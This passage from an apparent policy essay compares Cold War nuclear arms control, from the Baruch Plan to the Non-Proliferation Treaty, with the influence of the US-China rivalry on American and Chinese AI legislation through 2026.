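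The treaty's other gaps have also grown. In 2007, China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile and scattered debris across the satellite's orbit without breaching Article IV. Barentine and Venkatesan argue in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us* (2026) that the institutions built during the Cold War to govern space no longer work. Ely Sandler, a technology policy expert, proposes an annual conference on space like the one on climate change (Harvard Gazette, *Updating Cold War-era Outer Space Treaty long overdue. But big hurdles loom*, 2026).

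Verification is also being discussed again. In November 2026 three think tanks concluded in a joint report that checking satellites for nuclear weapons is feasible, if difficult, and suggested inviting inspectors before launch. The United States, Russia and China have recently agreed to hold talks on nuclear risk, and Cotterell thinks they could discuss verification there. Russia would have to accept the kind of inspection that Moscow was wary of in 1963, and it would have more to hide now if the reports about its activities are true.

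## Did Cold War rivalry produce controls on nuclear energy and weapons?

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed in 1946, mostly because the United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other. Yet over the next 22 years the two countries helped create an inspection agency, a hotline, a partial ban on nuclear tests and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Each required far less of them than the 1946 plan would have.

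### An international owner for dangerous materials

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses. The State Department asked Dean Acheson, its under secretary, and David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, to prepare the American position. Their consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, finished a plan in March.

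*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, published online by Atomic Archive, concluded that inspection alone could not work. A reactor that makes power can also make plutonium for a bomb. If countries could run reactors as long as they did not misuse the plutonium, inspectors would have to judge each country's intentions, and rivals would be tempted to cheat. The report therefore proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the UN, rather than national governments, own or lease the world's uranium and thorium and operate every plant that made dangerous material. If anyone else opened a uranium mine, that would itself be a violation and a "red light", whatever the owner's purpose.

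Countries would keep most research and the safer kinds of power reactor, under license. The Authority would study atomic explosives itself, because an agency that only policed others would soon know too little to recognize a new danger. Its plants would be spread across many countries, so if one government seized those on its territory, the others would be warned and would still have plants on their own territory.

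Part of the plan rested on a technical mistake. The consultants hoped to "denature" uranium and plutonium by adding another isotope, so that the fuel would run a reactor but not readily explode. Other scientists soon called this impractical. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies these negotiations for lessons about AI, says later events showed they were right. The political difficulty was greater. The consultants thought the problem would become "both hopeful and manageable" once rivalry was removed, but removing it required the rivals to agree.

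The consultants left the timetable to diplomats. They wrote that the order of the steps might affect whether governments accepted the plan, but not whether it worked. They also reassured American readers that the United States would still have its plants during the transition, and so would be "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down. The report soon became public, so Soviet officials could read this reassurance too.

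### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a financier in his seventies whom Congress trusted. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. He revised it to leave more of the mining and refining to private companies and to add penalties.

In his speech to the Commission on June 14, which Atomic Archive has published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. He also wanted to stop the five permanent members of the Security Council from using their vetoes to block it, because a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. Critics, including Acheson, thought the veto was not worth a fight, because the real remedy if a great power broke the treaty would be war, and a veto could not prevent the others from declaring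 one. Zaidi and Dafoe share this view and add that Baruch had oversold the issue to the American public, which left him little room to compromise.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws. Governments would consider how to ensure compliance only after the ban took effect, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office.

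The American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Bedell Smith, called this proposal "thoroughly disingenuous". In a cable to Washington, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, he urged the United States to recapture "moral ascendancy" by offering to discuss the control of all weapons. The talks had become partly a contest for prestige within two weeks of Baruch's speech.

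### Inspection first or disarmament first

The two plans put the steps in nearly opposite orders.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First step | A survey of uranium and thorium, including Soviet deposits | A ban on atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up last | The United States destroys them within three months |
| Checks on Soviet territory | Early | After the ban, in a form not yet decided |
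| If the plan collapses halfway | The United States has its bombs and knows where the Soviet uranium is | The United States has no bombs and does not know what the Soviet Union is building |

The United States and the Soviet Union each proposed an order of steps that was safe for itself. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. Baruch's plan required it to give up both before the United States gave up anything. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, since Washington could abandon the plan after the first stage and lose little.

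Negotiators can often solve such a problem by dividing it into small, equal steps. Each side scraps ten missiles, checks that the other has done so, and scraps ten more. The two sides could not make equal trades in 1946, because the United States had bombs to give up and the Soviet Union had only secrets, such as the locations of its uranium mines. If a deal failed, the United States could rebuild its bombs, but the Soviet Union could not make those locations secret again. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have revealed targets for American bombers.

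The condition from the argument about fear, (1 − p)h > g, gives the same result. For Washington, the gain from its own bomb (g) was large because the bomb offset a much bigger Soviet army, while the harm from a Soviet bomb (h) seemed small because officials expected the Soviets to need many years to build one. For Moscow, h was large, but so was p, the chance that the Americans would inspect Soviet mines and then keep their bombs.

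On December 30 the Commission approved a report that largely followed the American plan, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and never received it. The talks continued until late 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

### How close the two sides came

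Zaidi and Dafoe think that agreement was never close. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They doubt that better information or clearer policy would have saved the plan, though American policy was muddled. One war plan from January 1946 assumed that the air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven. Zaidi and Dafoe also think that by mid-1946 Washington was negotiating only for propaganda.

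Soviet documents are a good test of this claim, since Stalin had no need to impress the public in secret cables to his foreign minister. They show one real concession, described in the historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center. In October 1946 the Soviet physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn warned Moscow that it seemed to oppose any kind of verification. On November 7 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested proposing permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved two days later. So by the December vote, both sides accepted inspection in principle.

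The United States and the Soviet Union still disagreed about almost everything else. The inspectors Molotov proposed would have worked within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto. The Soviet order of steps did not change either. A November 1948 draft directive to Soviet diplomats still treated quotas on atomic production as useless without a ban on the weapons. Stalin had launched a crash program to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said 40 years later he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Holloway thinks the Soviet leaders wanted a coherent alternative to Baruch's plan, whether or not they wanted an agreement.

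Zaidi and Dafoe are therefore probably right about the Baruch Plan. It is less clear whether a more modest agreement was possible, because neither government offered one. In 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, urged Washington to seek a ban on testing hydrogen bombs before anyone had exploded one. Other countries could have detected such a test from a distance, so the ban would have needed few or no inspectors. The United States carried out its first test that November.

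The years of the US nuclear monopoly, from 1945 to 1949, are the closest historical case to winning the race first and regulating later. That monopoly was a much stronger position than the current US lead of four to eight months in AI. The United States did offer to share control, but it kept building bombs during the talks and wanted to keep its advantage until the last stage of the plan.

Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly more forcefully. In a 1949 book, the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to attack Soviet atomic facilities with atomic bombs unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan. The United States lacked the public support and the military means for such a war. It had only about 50 bombs in 1948 and did not know where many of the targets were.

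### Atoms for Peace and the atomic agency

In December 1953 President Eisenhower made a much smaller proposal to the UN, called Atoms for Peace. Governments would contribute nuclear material to an international agency, which would help other countries use it for power, medicine and farming. Eisenhower presented the plan as a way to share civilian technology and prevent the spread of weapons. Röhrlich, a historian who has written a book about the agency, writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* that Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear technology seem legitimate despite its risks, draw attention away from its military side and shape the new world order. Röhrlich argues that regulating a technology is also a way of claiming leadership in it.

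The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 with both superpowers as members. It owned no mines, ran no power plants and could inspect only where a government had agreed to it, often in return for help. Oppenheimer's group would have considered this far too weak. Röhrlich observes that governments adopted the instruments they could agree on, not the most foolproof ones.

The contest for prestige also spread nuclear technology. The United States signed cooperation agreements with dozens of countries and trained their scientists. The Soviet Union supplied reactors to its allies and helped China's bomb program until the two countries fell out. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. Soviet officials had warned the Americans 20 years earlier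 that reactors for peaceful use would also produce material for bombs.

Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that when no cartel regulates sales, more suppliers enter the market and compete harder, which makes it easier for buyers to get what they need for a bomb. After the Indian test, the United States, the Soviet Union and other suppliers began to agree on common export rules. Rivalry therefore helped create the agency, but also some of the dangers the agency now polices.

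Governments would probably have created some kind of atomic agency even without the Cold War. Röhrlich notes that they founded the International Telegraph Union in 1865 because a new technology crossed their borders, and that similar demands followed for aviation and the internet. The IAEA's early years still offer some hope to supporters of China's new AI organization. The IAEA was created largely for prestige and later acquired real duties, although that took 11 years and another treaty.

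### What had changed by 1963

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for 13 days the two countries were close to war. Messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive, and Washington needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of them. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, known as the hotline, which they relied on during the Middle East war of 1967. The hotline did not limit any weapons or require the two sides to trust each other. It is the simplest case of rivalry leading to a rule, since friendly governments have little need for such a link.

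In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Talks on a test ban had begun in 1958, after fallout from an American test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and caused protests around the world. The Cuban missile crisis gave Kennedy and Khrushchev another reason to finish the talks.

| | 1946 | 1963 |
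| --- | --- | --- |
| Who had the bomb | Only the United States | Both countries, along with Britain and France |
| Experience of danger | Two destroyed Japanese cities, but no crisis between nuclear powers | The Cuban missile crisis |
| What checking required | Access to Soviet mines and factories | Instruments outside Soviet territory |
| What the rule demanded | Giving up the bomb and most of the atomic industry | Testing only underground |

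The first change, parity, was closer to mutual vulnerability. In 1963 the United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but each country could now destroy many of the other's cities. This removed the worst difficulty of 1946, because both sides could make the same promise at the same time. Zaidi and Dafoe list parity among the few changes that might have made an agreement possible earlier.

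The negotiations of 1963 also show how much verification mattered. Kennedy and Khrushchev both said they wanted to ban all tests, including those underground. Aircraft could collect radioactive dust from an explosion in the air, as American planes had done after the first Soviet test in 1949, and satellites would soon watch for explosions in space. But seismographs could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States therefore asked for at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. The two governments banned the tests they could detect from a distance and allowed the rest. Mutual vulnerability and the memory of Cuba were the same for both kinds of test, so the difference in verification probably explains why underground tests were not banned.

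Each side gave up little under the 1963 test ban because it could continue testing underground, so g was small (last row of the table). That makes it hard to tell whether the agreement succeeded because the rivalry had changed or because the diplomats had asked for less.

A Hoover Institution paper draws on the late 1950s and early 1960s to argue for a détente between the United States and China based on AI arms control. That period is a more promising comparison than 1946, because both countries already have advanced AI. But outsiders cannot detect the training of a model the way they can detect a nuclear explosion, and there has been no AI crisis comparable to the Cuban missile crisis. Zaidi and Dafoe add that AI, unlike a nuclear arsenal, has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful. Two equally strong AI powers might therefore still see a reason to race.

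### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as collusion

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 divides its members into two groups. It recognizes the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had all tested a bomb before January 1, 1967. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA inspections. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five nuclear-weapon states promise to work toward disarmament, as Hunt explains in *The Nuclear Club*, a history of the treaty.

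*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) explains the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as collusion between the superpowers. The United States had seen France become more independent of NATO after getting the bomb, and the Soviet Union had seen China become an open opponent. Both superpowers therefore wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further, but neither wanted to do the work alone, partly because its rival might take advantage.

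Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a superpower gains 5 by stopping another country from getting the bomb but loses 4 by applying the pressure needed. If the superpower acts alone, the country may turn to the other side for protection, a further loss of 3. The total is then 5 − 4 − 3 = −2, so the superpower does nothing. If both superpowers apply pressure, each loses only 2 and keeps its allies, for a net gain of 3.

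Even together, the superpowers cannot coerce every country. They might have the resources to coerce five, for example, but not 30. Coe and Vaynman therefore argue that collusion between the superpowers works only if most countries comply voluntarily, in exchange for benefits such as peaceful technology and the assurance that their neighbors will not build bombs. They found evidence of collusion in the negotiation of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Data on how the superpowers reacted when countries refused to join or broke the rules also supported their theory.

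In the review forum *Nonproliferation and Proliferation*, introduced by Maddux (2017), Leopoldo Nuti gives more weight to Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany and to the approach of strategic parity, which pushed both superpowers to stabilize Europe. His account differs more on why the superpowers cooperated than on how rivalry led to controls, since the Soviet Union could keep the bomb from West Germany only with American help.

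A more serious objection is that the rivalry also protected countries that refused to comply. When Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan's help against them. Harold Brown, the US defense secretary, explained that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear program, but "we will now set that aside for the time being". Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland find in *A subtle call to greatness* that other countries outside the treaty could also evade pressure while there were two superpowers, and that American nonproliferation policy became much stronger after the Cold War. The treaty's members extended it indefinitely in 1995, four years after the Soviet Union ceased to exist.

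If enforcement improved when the rivalry ended, the treaty is good evidence that rivals can cooperate against third parties but weaker evidence that rivalry helps. Collusion helped the superpowers overcome some of the obstacles their own competition had created. Kissinger and Allison hope that the United States and China will act as "duopolists" in AI, which would require similar collusion. That would fail if either country valued an ally's help more than restraining that ally, as Washington did with Pakistan.

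### The four questions applied

| Rule | Did the rivalry come first? | Was it a motive? | Would the rule have come without it? | Was it binding, and did the parties obey? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Yes, though it was still growing | Yes, for proposing a plan and for refusing one | Governments would have needed it less but might have accepted it | Never adopted |
| Atomic agency, 1957 | Yes | Yes, through prestige | Probably, in some form | Binding, but with few inspections at first |
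| Hotline, 1963 | Yes | Yes | No | Both sides used it, but it limited no weapon |
| Test ban, 1963 | Yes | Partly, along with fear of fallout | Unlikely, because there would have been far fewer tests | Binding, and the three signatories moved their tests underground |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Yes | Partly, along with trouble from allies | Possibly, under one dominant power | Binding, and most members obeyed |

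The Non-Proliferation Treaty has the best record of the five. More than 30 countries have explored building nuclear weapons, and nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, while North Korea joined and later left. American alliances also helped keep the number low by giving countries such as West Germany and South Korea less reason to build a bomb.

The nuclear-weapon states have a worse record of keeping their side of the bargain. The Carnegie Endowment argued in 2017 that nearly 200 countries will continue to support this order only if the few with nuclear weapons show they are willing to give them up.

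### The costs

The rules came too late to prevent the arms race that Oppenheimer's group had feared. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, there were fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959. None of the agreements of the 1960s limited how many warheads the superpowers could build, and the world total peaked at around 70,000 in the mid-1980s. The test ban did not slow the development of new weapons much, because both superpowers carried out most of their tests after signing it.

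The two countries later agreed to limit and then cut their arsenals, but most of those limits have since collapsed. In 2019 the United States withdrew from the 1987 treaty on ground-launched missiles. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, which allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. That year it also withdrew its ratification of a complete ban on nuclear tests, which the United States had never ratified. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the collapse of such treaties to a wider breakdown in relations. New START's terms did not allow an extension beyond February 2026.

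China was never a party to the missile treaty or New START, and it has been expanding its arsenal. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, published in January 2026, warns of a three-way arms race among the United States, Russia and China. A new limit would be harder to negotiate than the old ones, because each country would have to consider two rivals. If the United States wanted as many warheads as Russia and China had together, and each of them wanted as many as the United States, no set of numbers would satisfy all three.

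## What the competition has done to AI law inside each country

American opponents of AI rules have argued since at least 2018 that if the United States regulates, China will take the lead. That year Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The argument has often prevailed in the White House but has been less successful in Congress, and several states have passed AI safety laws despite it. China's government faces a similar dilemma. It wants its companies to catch up with American ones, but since 2023 it has required them to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public.

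### The China argument in Washington

| Decision | Who used the China argument | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeal of Biden's executive order, January 2025 | David Sacks, after the repeal | Repealed |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, mid-2025 | The Trump administration | The Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| AI action plan, July 2025 | The White House | Adopted |
| Ban on state AI laws in a defense bill, late 2025 | Trump | Failed, and Trump issued an executive order against state laws |
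| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Its sponsors, as a reason to regulate | Led to a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act |
| Calls to slow down AI, September 2026 | Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson | A voluntary accord and no law |

Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". He cited DeepSeek's R1 model as proof that the race was close. But Trump had promised months earlier to repeal the order, and he did so on the day DeepSeek released R1, so R1 cannot have been the reason for the repeal.

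The first real test in Congress was over preemption, when federal law overrides state law. In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill, a huge tax and spending package. The House passed the bill with the ban, but the Senate removed the ban. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) recalls the administration arguing "at every turn" that even basic transparency rules would surrender the American lead to China.

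Opposition to the ban was weaker than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had agreed on a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate. She then withdrew, partly because she thought it would let technology companies go on exploiting children and artists. Once the deal had collapsed, even Cruz voted to remove the ban. The concerns that defeated it mostly had little to do with China. A senator could worry about China and still vote to remove the ban, because it would have stopped the states from acting for ten years when Congress had passed no rules to replace theirs.

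Three weeks later, the White House published an action plan, which did not face such a vote. It opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and it calls for removing regulatory barriers and discouraging state AI rules. But it also calls for federal agencies to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and for orders of synthetic DNA to be screened. The administration was evidently willing to keep safety measures that it could defend as national security.

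In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered attaching a new ban on state AI laws to the annual defense bill. Alvarez (2025) reports in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that Trump supported them on social media the next day and warned that China would easily catch up unless the United States had a single federal standard. Congress again left the ban out. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the department would have to convince a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

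Through the end of 2025, the argument succeeded where Trump could act alone but failed where Congress had to vote. This is weak evidence that the argument had much influence, since Trump wanted lighter regulation anyway.

### State laws that passed anyway

The argument may have had more effect in California. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Transformer reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He said the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and so might give the public a false sense of security. Lobbying by companies may well have influenced him, but the companies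 had many complaints about the bill, and it is hard to say how much the one about China mattered.

A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. According to the policy organization Center Forward (2026), it requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and to report incidents, and it protects employee whistleblowers. New York followed with the RAISE Act. Illinois then became the first state to require yearly independent safety audits of frontier AI labs.

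Trahan thinks the Californian law has "debunked" the China argument, because it has been in force since January and the state is still home to many of the world's top AI companies. This shows that a disclosure law did not drive companies out within a year. It is weak evidence about the effects of stricter laws, such as the one in Illinois, or of the tests before release that SB 1047 would have required. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that runs through June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do had become law. A law of that kind places little burden on companies, so it is a poor test of whether regulation makes the United States lose its lead.

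The same finding suggests how rivalry might have mattered. A state can pass a bill more easily if it can't be accused of handing the AI race to China, so sponsors may have trimmed their bills in advance to avoid that accusation. But they would also have trimmed them to avoid a fight with the state's largest employers, and the resulting bills would look the same.

### The federal bills of 2026

After the Mythos announcement, the administration considered government vetting, but the executive order that Trump signed at the start of June 2026 provided only for voluntary reviews by federal agencies. A day later, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. According to Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI proposed what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones. OpenAI had used China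 very differently in its arguments the year before, when its comments on the action plan mentioned the country more than 30 times, in support of every policy it wanted.

Two days after the blueprint, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) sets out its main terms:

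- Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The draft defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage.
- The plan would have to cover the security of unreleased model weights, the response to safety incidents, and risks from models used inside the company, including models that get around human oversight.
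- Violations would cost up to $1 million a day.
- For three years, states could not enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. They could still regulate how people use them.

The sponsors also talked about the race, but they used it as a reason to regulate. Obernolte said the draft would help ensure that the United States "continues to lead the world in AI", and Trahan said it would put the country in a position to set the global standard. This is close to Smuha's idea of a race to regulate, in which good rules help a country compete. But almost any sponsor would say this about almost any technology bill, so it is weak evidence that rivalry caused this one. The risks that models like Mythos had revealed better explain the timing.

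The strongest objections were about the draft's effect on state law. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. A document from Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". State attorneys general could still enforce the new national standards. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but advised Congress not to pass it unless it preempted less state law and gave the federal government somewhat stronger powers.

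In July Obernolte introduced the part about frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. It would require model cards (short public descriptions of a model), risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill kept the three-year limit on state laws.

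### September 2026

The China argument became prominent again when Amodei, Musk and Altman called for a slowdown. In Ireland, Trump replied that he wanted to keep the American lead and claimed that "negative forces" were warning of "things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Speaker Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves and that with a moratorium on AI development "we will lose our edge to China" (Roll Call, 2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*).

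The main bills did not propose a moratorium. The FRONTIER Act called for plans, audits and reports. A bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. The bill closest to a moratorium, by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Johnson's argument is strongest against a pause that binds only American companies, but that does not mean an audit would make the United States lose its lead. Alexander estimates, as described earlier, that the cost of such rules is tiny.

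None of these bills had enough support to pass. Johnson's warning was one reason, since a speaker can keep a bill off the floor. Other reasons were that few working days remained before the midterm elections, Democrats disagreed about preemption, and many Republicans wanted the industry to write the first version of any rules. Several senators said their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its weekly lunch. Thom Tillis, the one senator who had voted to keep the 2025 ban on state laws, rejected Trump's description of AI risk as a "hoax", but he too wanted regulation to start with the companies.

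On September 29 Trump met the heads of the leading companies and announced the voluntary accord discussed earlier. He praised their "self-policing" and said the government would "never stifle" AI because "we're leading by a lot" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). In June Sacks had defended the same policy by arguing that the lead was small.

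### After the midterms

In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with early results giving them up to 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first months of 2027. He suspects it will include mandatory testing, government approval for the most powerful models and narrower preemption. With 56 seats, Senate Democrats would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require.

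Trump could still veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. On those early results, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican members of the House, far more than four. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the risk of a veto to push Congress toward lighter rules. Hashim hopes that Trump will sign a bill he would have rejected a year ago, partly because AI companies have begun to soften their opposition.

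Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The new version would place independent evaluators inside the largest laboratories, require developers to report near misses as well as accidents, and let the government pause a model when its developer fails to deal with a catastrophic risk. It will test the China argument harder than the July version did, because a pause would reduce the American lead. If Congress passes the pause power despite the objection that China would not stop, it will have rejected the China argument where it is most plausible.

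The new majority doesn't guarantee a single national law either. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) says a federal standard is possible but expects the patchwork of state laws to survive.

### Who promotes the race story

Technology companies have used the race with China to win support for a wide range of policies, according to a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues that the Transformer investigation draws on. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale AI had won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022. Meta funds the American Edge Project, whose chief executive has argued that uncoordinated state laws would give China a chance to pull ahead. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that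 China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that Altman had been making a sales pitch.

Companies cite competition with China in support of opposite policies. Anthropic uses it to argue for keeping advanced chips from China, while Nvidia uses it to argue for selling them there. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, calls it "an open secret" in Washington that one can get anything done by attaching the word China to it. If she is right, people may often cite China to justify decisions they had already made for other reasons, and counting how often politicians mention it will overstate how much the rivalry matters.

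Transformer has its own ties, which the article discloses. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded two of the research groups that the article credits with shaping Biden's policy on China. A claim can be true even if the people making it benefit from it, and the article accepts that some people who talk about a race sincerely believe in it.

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and American fears of losing date largely from then. But Ó hÉigeartaigh and his coauthors argue that China is trying to spread AI through its economy rather than build AGI. The government's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed national strategy, is about this kind of adoption and mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government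 also hasn't gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a serious national push for AGI would probably require.

Both sides are partly right, because they are describing different races. China clearly wants to lead in AI as an industry. There is much weaker evidence that its government is racing to build AGI, though a secret program would leave little trace in a published strategy, and the heads of DeepSeek and other Chinese companies say that AGI is their aim. The difference matters for American law because a race to AGI is a reason to worry about pausing the most advanced models, while a race to put AI into factories and hospitals is a reason to worry about rules for ordinary users. The race to put AI to use has little bearing on whether OpenAI should admit an auditor.

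Political spending built on the China argument has not always succeeded. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". According to Hashim, it lost the only competitive race it entered in the 2026 midterms, in South Carolina, while funds that support AI safety did well. Democrats won almost everywhere that day, so these results reflect the party's success more than the influence of either kind of fund.

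### What the public thinks

Talk of an AI race has only modest effects on ordinary people, judging by an experiment Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published in 2019 in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. In June 2018 they surveyed 2,000 American adults, all of whom read that analysts saw an AI arms race beginning between the United States and China. Some participants, chosen at random, also read one of three messages: a nationalist case for staying ahead, a warning about the dangers of an arms race, or an appeal to common humanity. Everyone then rated two policies: investing more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and working hard with China to avoid the dangers of a race.

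The messages did little to change people's views. Those who had read about the dangers supported cooperation more than military investment, while the other groups supported the two about equally. Most people did not seem to think they had to choose between the policies. The experiment cannot rule out that the China argument turns voters against AI rules, because it did not ask about domestic regulation and a single paragraph is very little exposure compared with years of speeches and advertisements. But it does suggest that many Americans who want to stay ahead of China would also accept limits.

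Later polling had a similar result. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group founded by Eric Schmidt to strengthen America's position against its rivals, asked 3,128 adults whether the government should prioritize keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. Eighty percent chose keeping the rules, including 79 percent of Republicans, and 9 percent chose faster development. But the question did not mention China. Some of the 80 percent might have answered differently if keeping the rules had meant falling behind China, not just slower development.

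Public opinion seems to have become no friendlier to the race since then. A survey in the same December 2026 series as Trahan's essay is headlined *Poll: Voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown*. But voters could want a slowdown and still want to win the race, especially if they imagine that China would slow down too.

Trahan sees the midterms as a mandate. Voters in ten states decided more than 40 local measures on data centers, and chose limits in all but one. In exit polls, voters said that AI and data centers were a major factor in how they voted for Congress. Hashim, who also wants strong laws, doubts that AI decided many votes outside those local contests. The local measures are also poor evidence of what voters think about AI safety. People have objected to data centers mainly because of lost farmland, water use and electricity bills, and they could vote to keep one out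 of their county without having any view on dangerous models or on China.

### China's binding rules

China's main AI rules come from the Cyberspace Administration, which also censors the Chinese internet. It first regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022, then deepfakes in January 2023. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect that August, nine months after the release of ChatGPT. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The service must uphold "core socialist values" and may not produce content that incites people to overthrow the state.

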